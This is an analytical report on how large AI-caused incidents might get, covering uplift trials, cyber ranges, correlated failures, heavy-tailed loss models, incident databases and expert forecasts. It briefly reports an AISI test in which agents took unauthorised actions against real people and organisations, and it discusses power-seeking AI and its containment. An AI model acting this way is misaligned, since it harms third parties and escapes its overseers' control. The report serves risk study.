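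Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested one of these bottlenecks in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They describe it as the largest public randomised trial of whether language models, the technology behind chatbots, help beginners with laboratory skills that people could use for good or harm. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks they worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught them the procedures or told them which materials to use.

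Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The rest of the evidence slightly favors AI being helpful. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped at all. They also chose this analysis after the trial, because the planned comparisons had too few successes to be informative, so it is weaker evidence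 than the main result.

The transcripts show that the models didn't help more because they often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, though they gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This is good evidence that a chatbot of that time couldn't turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. But the models dated from mid-2025, and better models might not get sequences and materials wrong. Manual skill probably changes more slowly. The trial also covered only beginners working alone. An experienced biologist already has the practical skills and might need help only with the knowledge. A cyberattack may not require a laboratory.

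### Detection, containment and defence

How much damage a dangerous AI system does depends partly on the defenses against it. Carlsmith expects that by the time AI systems can seek power on a large scale, people will have much better ways to detect and resist them, including other AI systems that behave as intended. He thinks it plausible that people will keep containing AI failures even as those failures become more severe.

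At least one AI incident has already been contained quickly. On 28 July 2026, staff at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of AI agents' hacking ability. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But the agents had been active before anyone noticed, and they were running on AISI's own systems, where staff could easily shut them down. Victims of an attack from an unknown computer abroad would find it much harder to stop.

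Defenders can also use AI before an attack happens. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), defenders have reported significant advances in finding security flaws using recent models. If they find and fix a flaw first, attackers can't use it against anyone who has installed the fix.

However, AI defenders may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model that tends to write a certain flaw will also tend to overlook it, whether it is defending the software or testing it. The problem predates AI. Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently by different people to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents had written using 23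 different models, and again found many shared failures.

Two checkers that each miss 10% of flaws will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same flaws. Human reviewers could catch some of what the models overlook, but people with the same training also make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's result illustrates.

### When everything fails at once

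Shared blind spots could also make a single event very large. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that a small number of similar models will power many of the world's AI agents. A hospital's scheduling assistant and a bank's fraud detector might then have the same weakness, even though the two products seem unrelated. Even models from different companies may be alike, because developers train them on overlapping data and sometimes on text written by other models.

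Buying AI models from several suppliers may not do much to limit the damage from an incident. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied AI agents in financial markets and found that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. Two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated failures than two weaker models from the same company. When the agents faced misleading information, they failed together, and tracking error (deviation from a benchmark) rose to between five and seven times the level that random noise alone produced. It is not yet known whether the same happens outside finance.

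The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows what a simultaneous failure can do, although AI didn't cause it. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the security firm sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon protection software, and those that installed it crashed. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company had relied on tests from the previous March. The time stamps in CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) show that it had a corrected version ready at 05:27, 78 minutes after the faulty one.

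By then the CrowdStrike outage had affected about 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many belonged to companies that run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues scanned the internet-connected systems of 2,232 American hospitals and found disruptions at 759 (34%). About a fifth of the affected services had a direct role in patient care, such as access to health records and scans. Somebody had to repair each crashed computer by hand.

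An honest mistake by CrowdStrike that lasted little more than an hour caused losses on the scale of a national disaster. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* estimates that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. Healthcare companies lost the most, $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. The $5.4 billion total is nearly four times the $1.4 billion threshold between the two lower grades of Stix and colleagues' scale for loss of control.

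The outage is also evidence of resilience. Most of the hospital services recovered within six hours, and CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July. Tully and colleagues measured outages, not injuries or deaths, so the event is a much better example of severe economic harm than of large loss of life.

A fault in a widely used AI model might be easier to reverse than one in software that has to be repaired machine by machine. If customers use the model over the internet, its developer can restore the old version for all of them at once. But the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and restoring the old version wouldn't undo what AI agents had already done, such as sending payments or deleting files. Quick containment also does much less to limit damage that happens everywhere in the first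 few minutes than damage that spreads gradually.

### Rising cyber capability

An attacker could cause a simultaneous failure on purpose, and AI is getting better at the skills involved. AISI measures this partly by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth in a year instead of almost threefold. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then considerably exceeded the faster trend.

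AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a corporate network and has 32 steps. In results AISI published in May 2026, Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. The best models could barely manage beginner-level tasks as recently as 2024, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

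These ranges are easier than most real targets because the networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. AISI's estimates for long tasks also depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more. But AISI limits how much text a model can process in its task-length tests, which understates what the model could do with a higher limit. AISI doesn't claim to know how well these abilities would work against defended, real-world systems.

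If every company has different weaknesses, better AI hackers might cause thousands of separate break-ins, each costing its victim a few million dollars, rather than one enormous incident. A very large single event becomes much more likely when thousands of companies depend on the same program and an attacker finds a flaw in it. A faulty CrowdStrike update disabled 8.5 million computers, even though the company replaced it as soon as it could. An attacker with the same reach would try to keep the computers from recovering.

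## How does the spread of incident sizes set the chance of a very large one?

The chance of a disaster depends on how often incidents happen and how much their sizes vary, which insurers combine in a standard model. The total cost of incidents isn't enough to estimate that chance, because thousands of separate break-ins could cost as much as one outage that hits thousands of companies at once.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) models harm from advanced AI as a compound Poisson process. Events occur at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each does a random amount of harm. The total harm is the sum over all events. The basic version assumes that the rate is constant, that events are independent, and that every event's size comes from the same probability distribution, however many events there are. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*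 (2022) uses the same type of model for extreme damage from cyberattacks.

### From a rate to a probability

The exceedance probability, the chance that at least one event in t years is larger than a threshold T, follows in four steps.

1. Over t years, λt events happen on average.
2. A fraction P(X > T) of them are larger than T, where X is the size of one event. The average number of large events is therefore m = λt × P(X > T).
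3. Divide the period into n intervals so short that two large events almost never fall in the same one. Each interval has a chance m/n of containing a large event, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − m/n)ⁿ.
4. As n grows, this approaches exp(−m), so the chance of at least one large event is 1 − exp(−λt × P(X > T)).

If there are 100 events a year and one in 1,000 is larger than T, there are 0.1 large events a year on average, and the yearly chance of at least one is 9.5%. Over ten years the average is one large event, but the chance of at least one is only 63%, because some decades have several and others have none.

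The chance of a very large event in a given period depends only on the product of λ, the rate of events, and P(X > T), the probability that an event is larger than T. If the number of events doubles but all the extra ones are small, P(X > T) halves and the chance of a large event stays the same.

### Three ways to lose $10 billion a year

Suppose AI causes an average of $10 billion of harm a year. The three invented cases below all have this average, but they have very different chances of a large incident.

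| Case | Average number of incidents a year | Size of each incident | Yearly chance of one of at least $1bn | Yearly chance of one of at least $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: many small incidents | 10,000 | $1m on average, exponential | about 0 | about 0 |
| B: mixed sizes | 100 | $100m on average, Pareto | 46% | 0.06% |
| C: rare disasters | 0.1 | always $100bn | 9.5% | 9.5% |

In an exponential distribution, the chance that an incident exceeds size T is exp(−T/average), which shrinks extremely fast as T grows. In Case A, $1 billion is 1,000 times the average size, so the chance that any one incident exceeds it is exp(−1000), which is a decimal point followed by 434 zeros and then a 5. Even with 10,000 incidents a year, the chance that one of them exceeds $1 billion is practically zero.

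Case B uses a Pareto distribution, the simplest heavy-tailed distribution. The chance that an incident exceeds T is (minimum/T)^α, where α (alpha) is the tail exponent. A lower α makes large incidents more common. Here α is 1.5 and the minimum is $33.3 million, so the average is α/(α − 1) times the minimum, or $100 million. A $1 billion incident is 30 times the minimum, so about 0.6% of incidents are at least that large. With 100 incidents a year, an average of 0.61 are that large, and the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. An incident of at least $100 billion happens about once in 1,600 years.

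In Case C, a disaster happens once every ten years on average, so the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%, whether the threshold is $1 billion or $100 billion.

Whether Case B or Case C is more likely to produce a large incident therefore depends on what counts as large. An incident of at least $1 billion is nearly five times as likely in Case B, but one of at least $100 billion is more than 150 times as likely in Case C. The chances are equal for an incident of at least about $3.3 billion. Two people who agree on these figures could still disagree about whether mixed sizes or rare disasters are more likely to produce a shock, because one has a $1 billion incident in mind and the other a $100 billion one.

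Carpenter and colleagues estimate the expected loss from each kind of catastrophe by multiplying its rate by its average severity. This gives $10 billion a year in every case here, so the average alone can't distinguish them. They also calculate a variance, which measures how far losses spread around the average. This separates A from C, since the standard deviation of the yearly total is about $0.14 billion in A and $32 billion in C. It doesn't work for B, because a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 or less has infinite variance. A variance calculated from past incidents would keep jumping as new incidents were added.

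### When one event dominates the total

The cases also differ in how much of a year's harm comes from the largest incident. In Case A, the largest of the year's 10,000 incidents costs $9.8 million on average, about 0.1% of the expected yearly total. In Case B, the largest costs $1.9 billion on average, about a fifth of the expected total. A few terrible years raise that average, and in half of all years the largest incident costs less than about $0.9 billion. In Case C, most years have no harm, and a disaster accounts for the whole year's harm unless a second one happens in the same year.

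*Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) gives a more formal test for a heavy tail, based on the hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that a loss stops growing once it has reached a given size. If this rate falls towards zero as losses get larger, the tail is heavy. In Case A the rate is constant, so an incident that has already cost $10 million will cost another $1 million on average, just like a new one. In Case B, the expected further cost rises with the cost so far. Incidents that pass $1 billion end up costing $3 billion on average, and those that pass $10 billion end up costing $30 billion.

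Case B still has a finite average because, as incidents get larger, their frequency falls faster than their harm grows. With an exponent of 1.5, incidents ten times as large are about 32 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds about a third as much expected harm as the step below it, and the total stays finite. With an exponent of 1, incidents ten times as large are exactly ten times rarer, so every step adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. Below 1, each step adds more than the one before.

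When the exponent α is 1 or below, the average event size is infinite, and if events keep coming, one will eventually do more harm than all the earlier ones combined. When α is below 1, the total harm averages only 1/(1 − α) times the harm from the largest event, no matter how many events there are. For an exponent of 0.74, the total averages less than four times the largest event.

Damage has a ceiling, because there is only so much property to destroy and only so many people to kill. If the exponent stays below 1 right up to that ceiling, the average damage depends mainly on where the ceiling is. We would learn very little about the ceiling from years of ordinary incidents.

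### Where the model breaks down

Incidents are often not independent. Suppose half the harm in Case A comes from 5,000 separate incidents a year, and the other half from shared failures that happen once every two years on average and each set off 10,000 incidents in a day. The expected harm is still $10 billion a year, and each victim still loses $1 million on average. But each shared failure costs about $10 billion, so the yearly chance of an event of at least $1 billion rises from almost nothing to 39%. A database that logged each victim separately would show the same distribution of sizes as before.

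AI systems that rely on the same model could fail together, as computers did in the CrowdStrike outage. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) reviews evidence that cyber losses are tail-dependent, meaning that extreme losses tend to occur together. An analyst can still use the statistical model by counting the shared failure as one event, but must first work out which incidents would share a cause.

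The rate may also grow as people use AI more. If the rate in Case C stayed at 0.1 a year, the chance of a disaster within five years would be 39%. If it started at 0.1 and grew by 50% each year, there would be an average of about 1.3 disasters over the five years, and the chance of at least one would be 73%. The sizes may change as well. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that hacks were getting larger and that the most extreme breaches were increasing significantly faster than more moderate ones. A model fitted to ten years of such data would already be out of date.

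Even if the rate and the spread of sizes stayed constant, there may be too few large events to measure the tail. Suppose the exponent in Case B were 1.2 instead of 1.5, with the same average size. The chance of a $1 billion incident would rise only from 46% to 52%, but the chance of a $100 billion incident would rise almost fivefold, from 0.06% to 0.29%. The standard error of an estimated exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. With 24 events, an estimate of 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.3, so it would be hard to tell 1.5 from 1.2.

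The problem is worse for rare disasters. In Case C, there is a 37% chance that ten years pass without a disaster, and an analyst with only those ten years of data would estimate the rate at zero. Carpenter and colleagues warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far. They propose writing detailed stories of catastrophes that haven't happened and asking insurance underwriters to estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US government already does something similar for terrorism, and has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

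This would at least put numbers on disasters that a purely historical estimate ignores. But Carpenter and colleagues concede that until a catastrophe happens, there is nothing to check the underwriters' figures against. They also treat the errors as random, averaging out to zero. If the underwriters all make the same mistake, asking more underwriters won't correct it.

### How heavy is the tail of cyber losses?

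Researchers have much better data on cyberattacks and software failures than on AI incidents, and these categories overlap more as hackers adopt AI. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, measured how many people's personal data each breach exposed and found a tail exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1. The exponent was the same across types and sizes of organisation. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examines financial losses. Across 719 malicious data breaches, the average loss was 47 times the median, and losses in some other categories were consistent with an infinite average.

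In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the chance of a cyber catastrophe larger than any so far. An earlier dataset contained 24 catastrophes in 30 years, each costing at least $800 million, but only six came from the last decade. So they also used smaller events, which they called "kittens". They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into isolated losses and those that belonged to a wider event, which produced more than 150 events with at least two victims. They measured each event's size by the number of organisations that filed claims, adjusted for the number of claims available from each year.

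The best fit was a tail exponent of 0.74, which means that events ten times as large are about 5.5 times rarer. (Henderson and colleagues report 1.74, the exponent of the probability density, which is always one higher.) Extrapolating from this fit, they estimated that an event 100 times as large as the MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, would cost about $200 billion and happen once every 206 years on average. They find this fairly reassuring, since two natural disasters in the last 20 years have cost more than $200 billion.

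The 206-year return period is uncertain. It is an average over 10,000 resampled versions of the data, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Averaging return periods also makes disasters seem rarer than they are. If the return period were 20 years in half the versions and 400 years in the other half, the average would be 210 years. But the average yearly chance would be 2.6%, or about one event every 38 years.

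Converting victims into dollars is another weak point. Henderson and colleagues assume that 100 times as many victims means 100 times the cost, but they also cite evidence that the cost per record falls in larger data breaches. If cost rises more slowly, as the number of victims to the power 0.7, an exponent of 0.74 for victims becomes 0.74/0.7, or about 1.06, for dollars, and the average loss would be finite. They also point out that people react during an attack. As news of the NotPetya attack spread, companies it hadn't reached shut down their computers to avoid infection.

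The data don't establish that the tail is a power law. Henderson and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually falls off faster than any power law, fitted slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. They used the power law because they wanted a worst case. Similarly, *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* found that a lognormal and a Pareto distribution with an upper limit fit the sizes of large hacks equally well.

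These results make Case A a poor model for cyber losses, because exponentially distributed sizes would almost never produce such extreme events. They don't show whether the exponent is above or below 1. They are also weak evidence about deaths, since a cyberattack can reach millions of organisations without injuring anyone.

### What the AI incident databases count

To estimate the tail of the distribution of AI incident sizes, researchers would need to know how much harm each incident did, in dollars or deaths. The main databases mostly record only that an incident happened, and most of their information comes from the news.

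The AI Incident Database collects news coverage and merges the reports about each event into one numbered entry. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that part of the rise came from increased media scrutiny of AI, and that journalists cover only some of the harms.

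The editors' choices also affect the numbers. The database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, and Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against reading clusters of entries as a measure of how often harm happens. Many entries came from Kosovo because Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local news. Some of the 148 incidents were years old, including Google's failure to send urgent earthquake warnings to millions of people in Turkey in February 2023.

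An entry can represent almost any amount of harm. In the same batch, one entry covers a system that skipped graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona, and another covers Discord's wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users. Fraud is particularly hard to count. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) describes an investment scam called Quantum AI that has operated in many countries since about 2020. The scam has one central entry, but at least one of its fake celebrity endorsements has a separate entry.

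*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) looks at conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a user in the United States to consider suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025, which together covered between 10,000 and 110,000 cases. Two broad entries, one of them about figures OpenAI had published, accounted for nearly all the increase in cases.

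Mengesha and colleagues combined OpenAI's figures with data on how many people use ChatGPT, what proportion of them are in the United States, and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. They estimated that the actual number of such conversations was about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations in which people sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million. So total harm went up, while the chance that any one of these conversations went badly fell from about 60% to 33%. The estimates are rough, because they assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. But they illustrate why we can't tell from a rising count alone whether AI is becoming more dangerous: the count depends on how much people use AI, how often each use does harm, and how often anyone reports it.

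The OECD's monitor is larger and more automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, and generate a severity label. The system adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles will probably become a separate event, so a slow lawsuit can look like several incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for their self-harm cases in 2025, they found 77 matching entries. Three were left after they removed duplicates and general stories.

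By early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. At least two had harmed no one: a warning by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that advanced AI could wipe up to $500 trillion off the value of the world's assets, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention.

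### Can a language model measure severity?

Severity labels are closer to what the compound Poisson model needs. Of an early set of 99 incidents labeled in the AI Incident Database, 46 were negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, with 16 unclear. "Severe" means that a few people died or suffered grave injuries, or nearly did. Small incidents clearly outnumber large ones, but this would be true in both Case A and Case B.

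MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates far more incidents, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and scores each incident on ten types of harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of this method. Two human experts rated the severity of ten incidents, and their agreement scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several language models' ratings then matched the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts' original ratings had matched each other. However, the experts' original agreement was a low standard to meet, and ten incidents is a very small sample.

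More reliable ratings still wouldn't show how large the largest events are, because every event above the "catastrophic" threshold gets the same score. Case B and Case C differ almost entirely in the size of those largest events. The reports may also be incomplete or unrepresentative, and MIT advises treating the tracker's trends as indicative only.

### What more incidents would mean

A January 2026 statistical projection from a forecasting hackathon suggests that the AI Incident Database will record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. That is growth of 43% to 62% a year over five years, which roughly continues the 50% growth that Booth reports.

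The forecasters used Poisson regression and assumed that the expected number of incidents grows by a constant factor each year. They allowed the growth rate to change in 2021, when recorded incidents began to rise faster, and gave recent years extra weight. They also scaled up the latest year's count because its records were incomplete. They then ran random simulations to produce a 90% range. To test the method, they predicted the counts for 2022 to 2024 from earlier data. In 2024, when incidents surged, the method did much better than extending the recent average, but it did not do so in every year. They used the errors from this test to set the width of their range, so the test can't also confirm that the range is wide enough.

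The projection inherits the database's biases, and one person compiled half of the underlying reports. It also does not account for future regulation and assumes that growth never levels off, even once most people who want to use AI already do. Above all, it forecasts the number of entries in the database, not their severity.

If all the extra incidents came from the same distribution as those in Case B, the yearly chance of an incident costing at least $1 billion would rise from 46% to between 97% and almost 100%. The chance of one costing at least $100 billion would rise from 0.06% to between 0.4% and 0.7%. If the extra incidents were nearly all fake celebrity advertisements that cost each victim a few thousand dollars, neither chance would change much. Scams and impersonation were the largest group of entries added from May to July 2026, making up 27 of the 148.

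## How severe do forecasters expect AI incidents to be?

Past incidents are a poor guide to how large the largest future ones will be, so researchers also ask people for estimates. Some of the most useful come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It was the panel's ninth survey. Nine months earlier, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in the institute's *Wave 2* (2025). About a third of those experts worked at policy think tanks, and the rest were computer scientists, economists and people from industry in roughly equal numbers.

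### A disaster the size of a plane crash

The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%.

The death threshold is much easier to meet than the financial one. A fault that brought down one small airliner could be enough. The CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies an estimated $5.4 billion, so a similar failure would have to be about 18 times as expensive to meet the financial threshold. Most of the 62% therefore probably comes from the death threshold. An event could meet that threshold easily and still be far smaller than the disaster people have in mind when they talk about an AI Chernobyl. The attacks of September 11 killed almost 60 times as many people as the threshold requires.

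Panellists also estimated when the event would happen, assuming it happened at all. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% probability that the event happens at all gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The same calculation for superforecasters gives about 18% and 35%.

These products are only a rough guide, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of the event at 20%, 60% and 90%, and the chance that it arrives by 2031, if it happens at all, at 50%, 10% and 25%. The medians are 60% and 25%, which multiply to 15%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 10%, 6% and about 23%, so the median forecast for the event by 2031 is 10%.

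With that caution, the figures imply an annual chance of about 3% to 5% from now until 2050. That chance is surprisingly steady, since AI is improving fast and one projection has recorded incidents growing 6 to 11 times by 2030. Perhaps panellists expect nearly all the extra incidents to be small, or expect defences to improve about as fast as the threats.

Panellists most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as possible causes of such an event. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

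Several of these would be hard to attribute to AI. If a power grid fails during a heatwave after an AI system rewrites some of its software, people may die over several days in hospitals and overheated flats. Investigators would have to decide whether to blame the software, the weather or the company that ran the grid. Military cases are even harder. If an officer approves a strike on a target that AI suggested and 50 people die, a strict judge might attribute the deaths to the officer, though a more lenient one might say that AI-driven events of this size have already happened. The 62% therefore partly reflects how forecasters expect people to assign blame.

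The panel also forecast losses from cybercrime, a very different kind of harm. In 2025, the FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, about twice the 2022 figure. If AI progress is slow, the median expert expects reported losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If progress is rapid, the forecasts are $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion. Assuming that losses rise evenly between those years, they would total about $217 billion from 2026 to 2031 with slow progress and $312 billion with rapid progress.

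Much of this crime would happen without AI, but the difference between the totals, about $95 billion, is a crude estimate of what faster AI progress would add. That is almost as much as the panel's $100 billion threshold, but it would come from a huge number of separate crimes, so none of it would make a harm event more likely. These are median forecasts, so the typical expert expects fraud losses to rise and sees a one-in-six chance of a harm event by 2031.

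### From 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity

The panel also forecast a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the median expert's probabilities. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical tasks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post about an earlier wave of the survey, objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). If so, the 1% figure doesn't cover a world where AI progress stalls, and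 the risk there would presumably be lower.

A catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity would cause more than 800 million deaths, about 16 million times the panel's 50-death threshold. The experts put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at between a twelfth and a sixtieth of the chance of a harm event. They therefore think a major harm event caused by AI, if one happens, will very probably fall far short of a global catastrophe.

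But the experts' forecasts imply a high average death toll, and nearly all of it comes from the outcome they consider least likely. A 5% chance of 800 million deaths is 40 million expected deaths, and even the 1% chance gives 8 million. A 62% chance of an event that kills 1,000 people gives only 620.

The forecasts also imply a tail exponent, which measures how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. A 62% chance of at least one event corresponds to an average of 0.97 events, and a 5% chance corresponds to 0.051, which is 19 times fewer. If deaths followed a Pareto distribution, the exponent would be ln(19)/ln(16,000,000), or about 0.18, and about 0.28 with the slow-progress figure. With either exponent, events ten times as deadly would be less than twice as rare. In Henderson and colleagues' data on cyber events, by contrast, events ten times as large were about 5.5 times rarer.

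In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, Scrooge McDuck, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, notes that plagues, wars and financial crises come in a range of sizes, with progressively fewer large ones. He would assume the same about AI harms until there is a good reason not to. It is hard to believe that a single distribution covers everything from transport accidents to the deaths of a tenth of humanity, but he thinks the evidence for the main alternative is too weak. In that alternative, a few people die in self-driving cars and some lose money to hackers, and then within a few years AI kills everybody at once, with almost nothing in between. He created a series of betting questions with rising death thresholds to find out what other people thought.

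The panel's figures don't show whether experts expect one dramatic event or many smaller harms, because they cover only the two ends of the range. An expert who expects many mid-sized disasters and one who expects none could give identical answers about 50 deaths and 800 million. Telling them apart would require asking about tolls in between, such as 10,000 or a million deaths. The larger forecast also doesn't require a single event. Any AI-related deaths within five years count towards it, so a long pandemic or several wars might qualify.

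In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach 10% of humanity. Some thought it wouldn't, because warning events would lead governments to impose protective rules first. These forecasters' low estimates depend on an earlier disaster being noticeable enough to provoke a response. If the earlier harm is too spread out to do that, they have reason to raise their estimates of the worst outcome.

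Panellists also disagreed about how much of the risk to attribute to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute divided each person's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by their estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial in their own right. Two people could agree on exactly what AI contributed to an engineered pandemic and still disagree about whether to call it an AI catastrophe.

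### Restrictions may come before the disaster

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

The experts think a restriction by 2030 is about three times as likely as a major harm event (50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) by 2031. Anyone who gives a restriction a 50% chance and a harm event a 16% chance must give at least a 34% chance to a restriction with no such event before it. That is at least two-thirds of the total chance of a restriction, though a smaller incident might still provoke one. The same warning about combining medians applies here.

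The panellists' reasons support this reading. Those who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI was already dangerous enough to restrict. They thought the first restriction might come through powers in Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later date argued that governments have less need to act while companies restrain themselves, and usually regulate how people use a product after its release. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them.

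A government could meet the panel's definition by delaying one model for a few months, which is a much smaller step than the worldwide controls some people expect after a disaster. A response could also be far too weak for the harm that provoked it. In December 2024, 22 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 69% chance that, if AI killed more than 1 million people before 2050, the policy response would be insufficient (*If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people*, 2024).

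### Why another group of experts gave much higher figures

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts that look far more alarming. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published the study in June 2026, but its 272 experts began answering in September 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. After three rounds, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 10% or more for each of 18 kinds of AI risk, out of 24, assuming that companies and governments take no new AI-specific precautions.

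The figures for the five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

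Even with what Saeri and colleagues call pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at no more than 1%.

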